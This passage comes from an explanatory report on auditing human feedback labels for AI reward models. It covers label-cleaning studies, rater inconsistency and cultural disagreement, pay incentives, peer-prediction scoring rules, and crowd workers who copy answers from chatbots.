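| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

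Removing suspect pairs usually worked better than flipping their labels for the other methods too. Yeh and Li tested both treatments with five ways of finding suspect labels on four datasets, and removal gave a higher average score in 16 of the 20 comparisons. Compared with no cleaning, removal raised the score in 13 of the 20 cases, and flipping raised it in only three.

Yeh and Li looked at 50 suspect pairs from HelpSteer2 to find out why flipping the labels did not help. Many pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products, and the answers were often generic or made up. Some of the suspect labels were also correct, so flipping them made them wrong.

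Removing the pairs flagged by the six-model vote raised the average score in 30 of the 32 combinations of dataset and training algorithm that Yeh and Li tried, so the benefit did not depend much on the training method. But reward models chose the suspect pairs and another reward model graded the results, so some of the improvement may reflect biases that these models share. In a second test, GPT-4o compared answers from models trained on the cleaned and original data, and its judgements also favoured removal by the six-model vote. Yeh and Li checked GPT-4o's judgements against human ones on 50 prompts and found good agreement.

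The benchmark cannot show how many of the suspect labels were wrong, because the datasets have no reference answers. Yeh and Li suggest that future work could build a benchmark with some human-verified labels.

### What people added in Skywork-Reward-V2

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used human checks in a very large project to clean preference data. They started with 40 million pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million to train a family of reward models. People could check only a small part of the data, so language models did most of the cleaning.

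The first stage ran in eight rounds. People checked a small set of pairs under a strict protocol, and language models labelled a larger set, using similar human-checked pairs as examples in the prompt. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on the language models' labels and tested it on the human labels. They then found new pairs similar to those the reward model had got wrong and sent them for labelling in the next round. This stage covered about a million pairs. In the second stage, models filtered the remaining tens of millions without further human work.

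Liu and colleagues tested the value of the human check in the first round by further training a reward model on data checked in different ways. Data checked only by language models raised the model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while data checked by people raised it by 2.3. Giving the language models human-checked examples added 0.9 points over language models alone.

Another test is more relevant to a crowd audit because it varied what the annotators had to work with. The same annotators checked three similar sets of pairs, each under different conditions.

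| What the annotators had | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No further checked data (starting point) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and both answers | 71.4 |
| The same, plus notes on what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines, code execution and AI assistants | 74.2 |

The first kind of check resembles ordinary re-judging, and it improved the score by only 0.4 points. Reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the 0.4 could easily come from differences between the sets rather than from the check. The full protocol's gain of 3.2 points is too large to explain that way.

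This suggests that what a re-judge can look up matters more than having a second person read the same text. CrowdWater players could do well from the photographs alone because the waterline is usually visible in them, but a false date in a chatbot's answer looks the same as a correct one until someone checks it.

A language model wrote the notes for each pair, and its input appears to have included which answer the original label favoured. If so, the notes could have steered the annotators towards that label, much as the visible names may have done on iNaturalist. The test measured how useful the checked data were for training, which is only indirect evidence of how many labels the annotators got right.

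Unlike Yeh and Li, Liu and colleagues found that flipping labels helped. When they added pairs from the discarded 14 million with their labels flipped, their best model's average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Part of the gain may come from having more data. Their method of finding bad labels may also have been more accurate, since it relied on a reward model trained on human-checked pairs.

Flipping suspect labels helps only if more than half of them are wrong. If 80% are wrong, flipping them all leaves 20% wrong, but if only 40% are wrong, it leaves 60% wrong. A developer could estimate this share by having specialists check a random sample of the suspect pairs. Until then, removing the pairs is safer than flipping their labels.

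### The missing audit

No developer appears to have published an audit in which an independent crowd re-judged a random sample of its feedback labels, though developers may well run such audits privately. Wu's study came closest, because new people judged a real developer's data without seeing the original labels. But the comparison was a by-product of another experiment, used selected short pairs, and did not measure the new raters' accuracy.

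*Value Imprint* (2024) describes an audit of Anthropic's dataset in which five researchers recorded the human values expressed in 6,501 preferences, such as concern for other people's safety or wellbeing. The researchers did not check whether the original rater had picked the better answer.

Outsiders can rarely check preference labels themselves because they lack the data. According to RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developer collected them. Public datasets can also lack what an auditor needs. Jha looked for datasets to study besides MultiPref but had to reject PRISM because only one person had judged each conversation. Nvidia at first published only average scores for HelpSteer2, although *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that an update added the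 individual annotations.

UltraFeedback, one of the datasets in the cleaning benchmark, has labels from GPT-4 instead of people. Wu mentions that a bug had distorted its scores, and that the corrected scores favoured a different answer in nearly half of all examples. Somebody found the bug only months after release, by inspecting the data by hand. If the corrected scores were right, the faulty labels were little better than chance, and by the agreement formula any group of re-judges would have matched them only about half the time. A sample of 200 pairs would have been enough to show that something was wrong.

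## When disagreement between raters is not error

The formula that estimates accuracy from agreement assumes that every item has a correct answer, as a river level does. But if one rater likes a breezy reply and another likes a plain one, there may be no correct answer for either of them to miss. Goodchild and Li accept this limit. They intend their approach for objective, replicable facts and call it "less likely to be applicable" to opinions or vaguely defined properties.

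Feedback labels differ from geographic reports only in degree, though, because many geographic properties are vague too. Goodchild and Li recount that researchers in the 1990s recognised that classes of soil and land cover are often too vague for people to agree on a true value, and came to prefer the word "uncertainty" to "accuracy". OpenStreetMap has had "tag wars", in which two contributors keep changing the type of the same feature. If one volunteer calls a patch of young trees forest and another calls it scrub, even a site visit may not settle the disagreement until somebody specifies how tall and dense a forest has to be.

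An area mapped as one class also usually contains a mixture of classes. Goodchild and Li therefore think it meaningless to ask whether the whole area is classified correctly, and recommend checking randomly chosen points instead. "Which answer is better?" has the same problem, because one answer may be more accurate and the other easier to read. Coyne recommends asking raters about such qualities separately, which would also make some of the ratings easier to check.

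### What the rater is there to do

Whether a mismatch counts as a mistake depends on the rater's role. Coyne describes three roles, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

**Extension** means that raters stand in for the developer's staff, who don't have time to judge everything. OpenAI described its InstructGPT raters this way. Its researchers wrote the instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. A label is wrong if the researchers would have chosen differently, so when two raters disagree, at least one has departed from what the researchers wanted. But two raters can also agree because they misread the instructions in the same way, so comparing labels with a sample judged by the researchers is a better test than checking whether raters agree.

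**Evidence** means that raters tell the developer something it doesn't know. This may be a fact, such as whether a chatbot has given the right dose of a medicine. Then a mismatch does mean that somebody is wrong, and the methods for checking river levels apply. Or the developer may want to know what a community thinks, for instance whether it is offensive to repeat the swear words in a popular song. Raters who answer for themselves are then like respondents in a survey. Suppose 60% of the public would take offence. Two people drawn at random will give the same answer with probability

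$$0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52.$$

When opinion splits 60 to 40, two randomly chosen raters agree only 52% of the time on average, even if the labels represent public opinion perfectly. Researchers can check the labels by testing whether a second group also splits about 60 to 40.

**Authority** means that raters make the decision. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature" that represents the public. Its decisions give the developer a reason to act even if the developer disagrees. His example is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but he thinks the public should have a say in whether the chatbot takes a stance. If a second panel votes the other way, that doesn't prove the first panel was mistaken, just as a change of government doesn't prove that voters were wrong last time. An auditor can still check that the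 developer chose the panel fairly and counted the votes correctly.

Developers seldom make the rater's role clear. OpenAI told its raters to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". One rater could take this as a question about company policy and another as a question about their own values. Anthropic mostly let the crowdworkers behind its early preference data interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Some of the disagreement that Wu and others later found in Anthropic's public dataset may reflect that choice.

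### Answers with no opinion behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters often lack the preferences they are asked to report. They start from a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. Many respondents seemed to answer without having an opinion. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

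Ghafouri and colleagues place raters' answers on a range from non-attitudes to genuine preferences. A non-attitude gives the developer no information. A constructed preference, which the rater forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, gives some information but may change with the wording. A genuine preference stays much the same when the rater is asked again later or in different words. Ghafouri and colleagues treat a fourth type, the measurement artefact, as a fault in the task or its execution, such as a rater not reading the answer.

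To tell these apart, they propose asking the same question again later, rewording it, reversing the order of the two answers, and comparing a rater's judgements on items that raise the same issue. They looked for natural examples in two datasets. In PRISM, people rated AI answers in their own conversations, and sometimes rated an identical exchange more than once. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) is the other dataset, in which 100 people rated 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. A few of those prompts mean nearly the same thing.

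In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a person gave identical exchanges scores that differed by at least 15 points. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. In one of the 14, a person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because the reply can seem either balanced or evasive. These counts don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers picked the cases for their inconsistency. They also had to judge which exchanges a person could reasonably have an opinion about.

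In PluriHarms, when the same person rated two prompts with equivalent meanings, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 comparisons. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to much the same request in different words.

Removing inconsistent annotators from the PluriHarms data probably reversed fewer harm verdicts than the 18.6% that Ghafouri and colleagues report. They simulated votes by groups of five and compared them with votes drawn from all annotators. Using only the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, in which case removing the inconsistent annotators reversed about 11% of verdicts.

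"Inconsistent" also has an unusual meaning here. The measure compares how much a person's scores vary within a topic with how much they vary across random prompts. Someone who gives every prompt about weapons a high score counts as consistent, while someone who scores a question about museum cannons differently from a request for a bomb recipe counts as less consistent. The more consistent half gave scores about 13 points higher on average, which would fit with some of them judging by topic alone. So although the experiment is good evidence that the choice of raters changes the verdicts, it is only weak evidence that the people removed had no real opinions.

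### Asking the same person twice

Two pools of raters can split evenly between answers A and B for different reasons. In one pool, nobody cares and everyone picks at random. In the other, half the people firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B. An ordinary audit, which compares one person's answer with another's, can't distinguish the pools because two people will agree about 50% of the time in either. If the auditor asks the same people again, the indifferent raters will repeat their answers 50% of the time and the firm ones nearly always. The indifferent pool's labels are worthless, but the firm pool's labels show a real division among users.

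In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories, where one answer in each pair drew on information about them. They were choosing the answer they would prefer to receive, so nobody else was better qualified to judge. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, and some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other answer.

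Within one pool of raters, the repeat rate also limits how often different people can agree on average, as long as nobody remembers their first answer. With a repeat rate of 68%, agreement of 65% is close to the highest an auditor could expect.

People may be more consistent when they describe answers than when they choose which one they prefer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. They gave the same rating for overall similarity in 16 of 24 cases and for similarity of meaning in 19 of 24.

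Repeat questions are cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between so that raters are less likely to remember their first answer. On a job of 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a bill of $5,000. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that the same rater may judge differently when working conditions change, so some repeats should come in a different session. To assess individuals, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats each. Even then, a rater who gives the same answer on 16 of 20 repeats could have a true consistency rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%, so the repeats will identify only the least consistent raters.

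Asking a rater the same question twice doesn't establish whether the answer is accurate, because a rater who believes a false claim will probably endorse it both times. It also doesn't reveal differences in interpretation. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look as reliable as someone who always takes it to mean "comforting". To find these problems, the auditor needs a second person or a reference answer.

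### Disagreement that follows background

Firm disagreements between raters can be related to their backgrounds. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) analysed eight datasets in which people from different countries rated content for safety or offensiveness. They grouped the countries into cultural zones, based largely on an international survey of values. In six datasets, knowing a rater's zone improved predictions of their ratings even after allowing for age, gender and, where recorded, ethnicity.

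Saakyan and colleagues then looked for items that only one of four broader cultural groups would probably consider unsafe. These made up roughly 10% of most datasets. One was a comment attacking the Roman Catholic Church, which none of the eight raters from more secular countries found offensive, but all five from more traditional countries did. If background made no difference, the chance of such a clean split would be about 1 in 1,300, but the researchers picked this example from a dataset of more than 4,500 items. The 10% figure is rough because a group could count with as few as three raters, and a stricter threshold reduces it to about 3%.

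An auditor who hires re-judges from the same country as the raters may get high agreement and never learn that people elsewhere object. Re-judges from another country may often disagree with the raters even when nobody has been careless. It would help to hire some from each country and compare the agreement rates.

A person's background is still a poor predictor of their views. In the PluriHarms data, annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variation in harm ratings, or 7% when Li, Mire and colleagues included interactions between traits. Features of the prompts explained 27%.

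### Which labels a second person can check

Feedback tasks range from those with a clear correct answer to those with none.

| Task | Example | What could settle it | What a mismatch suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that must run | Does this function sort the list? | Running it on test cases | Somebody is wrong |
| Factual claim | Is this the right dose? | A reliable reference | Somebody is wrong |
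| Written rule | Does this reply give financial advice? | The wording of the rule, in most cases | A mistake or an unclear rule |
| Harm | Is this reply about a drug too dangerous to give? | Facts about the risk, then a decision about how much risk to accept | A mistake, an unclear rule or different values |
| Tone | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Only what the developer or its users want | Usually a difference of taste |

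A developer can make more labels checkable by writing specific rules for raters to apply. Raters of Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind described in 2022, judged whether its replies broke rules such as "Do not offer financial advice". Two people who disagree about whether chatbots should discuss investments can still agree that a reply recommended buying shares. A second rater can therefore check whether the first applied the rule correctly.

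But rules don't cover every case. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) examines 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety. Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user was offensive, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. Better training might fix that mistake. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of correcting the user. Experts had given such replies a gold label of safe, but the policy was unclear about whether changing the subject was enough. An auditor who counted every departure from the gold labels as an error would blame both groups equally.

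Experts with a detailed rubric can disagree too. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 AI replies to invented mental health messages. They shared a written rubric and spent 90 minutes practising with it together. But only about 27% of the variation in their scores reflected differences between the replies, and they disagreed more about suicide and self-harm than about most other subjects.

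The raters disagreed most over whether a reply was clear about the chatbot's limits. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a score of 2 out of 5. Of the 170 replies that a colleague scored 4, this psychiatrist gave 163 a 2. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said a high score required the chatbot to remind users that it was an AI and not a professional. The colleague was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both would probably have given nearly the same scores if they had rated the replies a second time.

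Jafari and colleagues consider this conflict irreducible. A stricter rubric could still remove most of the mismatch in ratings, for example by requiring every reply to state that it comes from an AI. The two psychiatrists would then probably agree on nearly all the replies, but only because whoever wrote the rubric had chosen between their views. Their agreement would not be evidence that the reminder helps people in distress.

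## Raters who are paid alike or copy the same source

The way a project pays its raters can make them agree without showing that any of them is right, just as a stricter rubric could with two psychiatrists. If the same terms of work push a rater and a re-judge towards the same shortcuts, they will make the same mistakes, even if they never meet and both mean well.

Suppose a rater earns 50 cents for each pair of answers. Someone who spends three minutes on each pair, reading both answers and looking up a doubtful fact, earns $10 an hour. Someone who spends one minute earns $30. In one minute, a rater can see which answer is longer and better laid out, but can't check facts. Say the longer answer is better in 80% of pairs. Two people who always pick it will each be right 80% of the time and will agree on every pair. Two careful people who are also right 80% of the time, but whose errors are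 independent, will agree on only $0.8^2 + 0.2^2$, or 68%. All four would get the same score on known-answer items, but the two who didn't read the answers would have the higher agreement rate.

### Pay and deadlines in commercial rating

Reporters have found these pressures at firms that rate AI answers for large developers. Varsha Bansal spoke to ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a contractor whose workers rate the output of Google's Gemini chatbot, for the Guardian investigation *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* (September 2025). According to AllMind AI's summary of the investigation, the time allowed for a task had shrunk from 30 minutes to as little as 10. The Nation (2025) quotes an estimate that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 such workers across seven to ten contractors. If the other contractors set similar deadlines,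 hiring the re-judges from one of them won't remove the time pressure.

Pay varies, even for similar work. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* reports that GlobalLogic's first "super raters" earned $28 to $32 an hour, while later recruits, hired through other contractors, earned $18 to $22. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study in which platform workers in the Global South worked an average of 22.7 hours a week, about a third of them unpaid. It also quotes the sociologist Antonio Casilli as saying that workers mostly have to train themselves in their own time. People who study the guidelines without pay have a reason to skim them, and may well miss the same exceptions.

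Some contributors stop trying altogether. Futurism describes internal documents, obtained by the magazine Inc., about a Google training project that the labelling company Scale AI ran with supposed experts. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded it with gibberish, false information and reasoning copied from a chatbot, and many still got paid. None of these reports measures how many labels were wrong, and reporters hear more from unhappy workers than from contented ones. But the reports do show that workers on real projects have an incentive to hurry.

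### Why paying for agreement fails

If a developer who cannot check every label pays raters only when they match another rater, the raters can all earn the maximum by answering "A" to everything. Careful raters who are 80% accurate would match, and get paid, only 68% of the time.

Raters who are paid for agreeing with each other can end up giving the same answer without anyone organising it. Suppose they have to flag toxic comments, and 5% of the comments are toxic. If everybody is honest and 90% accurate, two raters agree on 82% of comments. A rater who notices that most comments are harmless and answers "not toxic" every time will agree with an honest rater on 86%, and so earns more even when everyone else is honest.

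Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed an alternative they called the peer-prediction method. The name now covers a family of schemes that score people by how their answers relate to other people's, with no reference answer. Their example is a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. A good product satisfies 85% of its buyers and a bad one satisfies 45%. A buyer who has a bad experience can work out that the next buyer still has a 54% chance of a good experience. If the site pays for agreement, the disappointed buyer can expect to earn more by reporting a good experience.

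Under peer prediction, the site treats each report as a forecast of the next one. A report of "bad" becomes a forecast that the next buyer will say "good" with probability 54%, and a report of "good" becomes a forecast of 71%. The site then scores the forecast against what the next buyer says, for instance by taking the logarithm of the probability it gave to that report. For the disappointed buyer, honesty has an expected score of −0.69 and lying has −0.75. (The site can add a constant so that nobody has to pay a fine.)

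The method has two weaknesses. The site must know the probabilities in advance, and honesty gives a buyer the best score only if the other buyers are honest. If all buyers always say "good", each scores $\ln 0.71$, or −0.34, while honest buyers average −0.63. To guard against collusion, Miller and colleagues suggest choosing at random whom to compare with whom after the reports are in, looking for suspicious patterns, and bringing in an outside expert if any appear. They also point out that if all the payments sum to zero, the raters cannot all gain by colluding.

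### Subtracting agreement across different items

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, found a way to make blanket answers worthless without knowing the probabilities. It requires each rater to judge several items. The score is the rate at which two raters agree on the same item, minus the rate at which one rater's answer on one item matches the other rater's answer on a different item:

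$$s = P(\text{match on the same item}) - P(\text{match across different items}).$$

Raters who always answer "A" match on every item, but they also match across different items, so they score $1 - 1 = 0$. Honest raters match more often on the same item because they are both responding to its content. If their errors are independent, their accuracy is $p$, and "A" is the correct answer to a share $\pi$ of the items, the score works out as

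$$s = 2(2p-1)^2\,\pi(1-\pi).$$

With $p = 0.8$ and correct answers evenly split between A and B, this is 0.18.

| What all the raters do | Match on the same item | Match across different items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "A" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Judge honestly, with 80% accuracy | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Copy one chatbot | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Many labelling projects use a scale instead of two options, and the plain version can then reward dishonest answers. If essay graders give marks from 1 to 5, an essay that gets a 1 from one grader is quite likely to get a 2 from another, so the graders can earn more by agreeing to call every 2 a 1. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) introduced the correlated agreement mechanism, which solves this by counting two answers as a match if they occur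 together on the same item more often than chance would predict. A 1 and a 2 would then match, so graders would gain nothing by merging them. Under this rule, no strategy has a higher expected score than honesty, and answering without looking at the item always has a lower one.

The problem with scales is common. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses. The condition that makes the plain version safe held for about a third of the questions with three possible marks and for none with more than three. Preference labels on an eight-point scale, like the one Anthropic used, would probably not meet the condition either.

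### The answer everyone can copy

The last row of the table shows a serious problem. Raters who all copy one chatbot score 0.50, nearly three times as much as honest raters. The chatbot's answers vary from item to item, so the scoring rule rewards them as if they were careful judgements in perfect agreement.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown described this weakness in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016). The earlier proofs assume that a rater learns only one thing about each item, from careful study. In practice, a student grading an essay can see its length and spelling mistakes at a glance. If all the students grade by length, they agree perfectly with almost no effort. Gao and colleagues prove that when people can see such signals, no scheme that uses only their reports and has no prior knowledge of how honest reports are distributed can guarantee that honesty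 earns the highest reward.

Copying can also spread gradually. Suppose a chatbot is 80% accurate and its errors are independent of people's. The first rater to copy it scores 0.18 without reading anything, the same as their honest colleagues. Once half the raters copy it, a copier averages 0.34 and an honest rater still gets 0.18. The copiers don't need to know about each other, since two people who paste the same pair into the same chatbot will usually get the same verdict. Similarly, volunteers who trace a map from the same misplaced satellite image reproduce its error without colluding.

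Experiments have given mixed results on whether people exploit such schemes. In one that Gao and colleagues cite, participants settled on uninformative answers that paid well, while in others they reported truthfully. Preference raters often choose between two answers, but one of the more reassuring studies offered many, as Shnayder and colleagues note. Having more options makes it harder for participants to settle on the same answer.

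### Comparing only items with the same chatbot answer

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fix in which the auditor asks a chatbot to label the items, groups them by its label, and calculates the correlated agreement score separately within each group. Raters then lose points for matching each other across different items only when the chatbot gave both items the same label.

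Among the items where the chatbot chose A, copiers always answer A. They match on every item and across every pair of items, so they score $1 - 1 = 0$. If the chatbot is 80% accurate, A is correct for 80% of this group, and an honest rater with 80% accuracy will answer A on $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2$, or 68%, of the items. Two such raters match across different items $0.68^2 + 0.32^2 = 0.565$ of the time. They still match on the same item 0.68 of the time, so they score about 0.12. The group where the chatbot chose B gives the same result. Honest raters score less than the original 0.18, but copiers no longer score above 0.

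An honest rater also scores 0 when compared with a copier, because a copier's answers carry no information beyond the chatbot's. If half of the other raters copy, the honest rater's average drops to about 0.06, and the auditor needs more items to tell honest raters from copiers.

The method has a full guarantee only under the strong assumption that, once the auditor has its own chatbot's answer, the answers that cheats copy add almost no information about the truth or about each other. Zhang and colleagues tested this with five language models and found that it generally failed, even when the cheats and the auditor used separate runs of the same model. A weaker assumption did hold when the cheats and the auditor used the same model. After allowing for the auditor's chatbot, honest people's answers were more closely related to each other than copied answers were to honest ones or to other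 copies. This is enough to catch what Zhang and colleagues call naive strategies, in which a rater answers some items honestly and copies or guesses the rest.

They then tried to find simulated cheats in two real datasets. One has 3,459 social media comments that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs, had rated as hateful, offensive or toxic. The other is MultiPref, the preference dataset that Jha studied. In each, they replaced up to a fifth of the raters with simulated raters who copied GPT-4, up to a fifth with ones who guessed at random, and up to a fifth with ones who mostly gave the majority answer. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen original rater scored higher than a randomly chosen cheat, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

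| Labels | Plain agreement | Correlated agreement | Dawid–Skene | Zhang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Offensive | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Toxic | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Preferred answer | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

The new method barely improves on correlated agreement for the social media comments, but the gain is large for preferences, and larger still in bad conditions. In the worst tenth of the simulated crowds, its figure was 0.77 or lower, while every other method's was 0.45 or lower, so those methods were ranking cheats above honest raters. Running the chatbot on half the items was usually enough to beat correlated agreement.

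These tests favoured the method in some ways. The auditor used the same model as the cheats, and no more than a fifth of the raters copied it. If all the copiers used a different chatbot, also 80% accurate but with unrelated errors, they would score 0.44, well above the honest raters' 0.12. Real chatbots share many errors, so the true figure should be lower. Zhang and colleagues suggest scoring each rater against several likely chatbots and keeping the lowest score. They also counted all the original raters as honest, which may have made the method look worse than it is, because some of those raters may have been cheats whom it was right to rank low.

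### What the repaired score still misses

A rater who blends their own judgment of an item with a chatbot's opinion can escape detection. For instance, the rater might label a comment toxic if either their own answer or the chatbot's is "toxic". Zhang and colleagues prove that if the copied answers keep any relationship that the auditor's chatbot doesn't account for, blending can score higher than honesty. They consider this unrealistic, because someone who has already done the work has little reason to cheat. But a conscientious rater who asks a chatbot for a second opinion is also blending, which seems quite likely to happen.

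The method also removes only the shortcut the auditor thought of. Raters who all choose the longer answer would still score up to 0.50 if length were unrelated to the chatbot's choice. An auditor could also sort the items by length, but each extra feature splits the sample into smaller groups.

The method also becomes harder to use as chatbots improve. If the chatbot is 95% accurate, honest raters who are 80% accurate score only 0.03, because most of what they know is already in the chatbot's answer. Telling them from copiers would take roughly ten times as many items as with the 80% accurate chatbot. Zhang and colleagues accept that the method suits subjective tasks and those where people are still the best judges, and they tested it on models from 2024 or earlier. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) suggests that crowd workers may no longer be the best judges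 in some text classification tasks. Chatbots agreed with human annotators about as closely as those annotators agreed with each other, while 165 crowd workers agreed with the annotators less. In such tasks, a score that rewards agreement between raters beyond what the chatbot's answer explains could reward the mistakes they share.

Gao and colleagues prefer to compare some of each rater's answers with those of a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, and to pay a fixed amount for the rest. Suppose careful reading takes 10 cents' worth of a rater's time per item and raises accuracy from 50% to 80%. If the developer checks 5% of items and pays $10 for each correct answer among those, a careful rater earns an extra $0.05 \times 0.3 \times \$10$, or 15 cents, per item on average. The reward doesn't depend on other raters' answers, so raters gain nothing by coordinating. Dasgupta and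 Ghosh had dismissed random checks as too wasteful at the scale needed. Gao and colleagues prove that, for all the suitable peer-prediction schemes they knew of, checks alone need fewer trusted answers than checks combined with peer prediction.

Trusted checks do not discourage a rater from copying an accurate chatbot, since the copied answers will usually pass. That may not matter much for a coding question, but if the question is about taste, the developer would be paying for human preferences and receiving a chatbot's answers.

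### How many raters use chatbots

Published estimates of how many crowd workers use chatbots vary widely, and nearly all come from writing tasks. In an early study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid MTurk workers to summarise research abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a chatbot for the task.

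Chatbot use among crowd workers now seems to depend heavily on the platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a short survey about drones in July and August 2025 and recorded what people typed and pasted. They flagged chatbot use by under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on MTurk, with about 50 people in each group. Everyone had an approval rating above 98%, so a high rating offers little protection. They also recorded internet addresses in case one person was running several accounts.

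According to Briefly's *AI training is booming*, Business Insider found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to accounts with AI-training companies, which prohibit the practice. Because one person can buy extra accounts, an auditor who assigns the original label and the second judgement to different accounts may be asking the same person twice.

Other studies look for AI agents that complete whole surveys. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that between 6% and 41% of participants failed its tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, disputes that the problem is so widespread, citing the company's comparison of 5,200 participants, in which detection rates outside MTurk were 1% or less. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*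 describes what appears to be the same study, with under 1% of responses flagged at 12 companies and about 16% at a thirteenth. Prolific funded the study, built the detector and sells access to participants, so the result needs independent confirmation. The studies also count different things, since a person who pastes one paragraph from a chatbot would count in Xu and Malkin's survey but is not an AI agent.

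One sign of chatbot use is that different people submit very similar text. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free-text answers from crowd workers. Of these, 44 had seen chatbot answers, and 14 of the 44 mentioned close similarity between workers' answers as a sign. A preference label contains no text to compare. If two raters both click "A", the auditor sees ordinary agreement whether the raters read the answers or asked the same chatbot.

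Nobody seems to have measured how often preference raters copy their choices from a chatbot. The rate could be lower than in writing tasks, because clicking is already easy, or higher, because most of the job is reading two long answers, which a chatbot can do in seconds.

How much copying distorts an audit depends on how often the rater and the re-judge both copy. Suppose raters, re-judges and the chatbot are all 80% accurate with independent errors, and the same share of raters and re-judges copy the chatbot. If that share is 8%, both people have copied on fewer than 1% of pairs, and the audit overestimates label accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points. If the share is 50%, both have copied on a quarter of pairs. The agreement rate then rises from 68% to 76%, and the audit estimates label accuracy at 93% instead of 80%. If 80% copy, the estimate exceeds 100%, which would at least reveal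 that something was wrong. On these assumptions, a developer could probably tolerate the rate of copying that Xu and Malkin found on Prolific, but an audit at their MTurk rate would be worthless.

### Volunteers and their points

Volunteers respond to rewards too. Both CrowdWater's game and Cropland Capture gave points for matching the crowd, and CrowdWater adds monthly prizes. Shnayder and colleagues mention Google Local Guides, which in 2015 gave people points for rating and describing places, and extra online storage worth $9.99 a month after 200 contributions. The program rewarded the number of contributions, not their quality, much like pay per item. Points can motivate people even when they can't be exchanged for anything. Miller and colleagues observe that chess and bridge players compete harder for them, and that reviewers on some websites work for status.

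Volunteers and paid raters probably differ mainly in what they lose by slowing down or stopping. A bored volunteer can close the app, but a rater who needs the money may keep clicking. Taking three minutes over a picture loses a volunteer a few points at most, while the rater in the earlier example loses two-thirds of an hour's income. Pay also has advantages. It lets a developer require qualifications and cover the time raters spend looking things up, and looking things up greatly improved the checked data in Skywork-Reward-V2.

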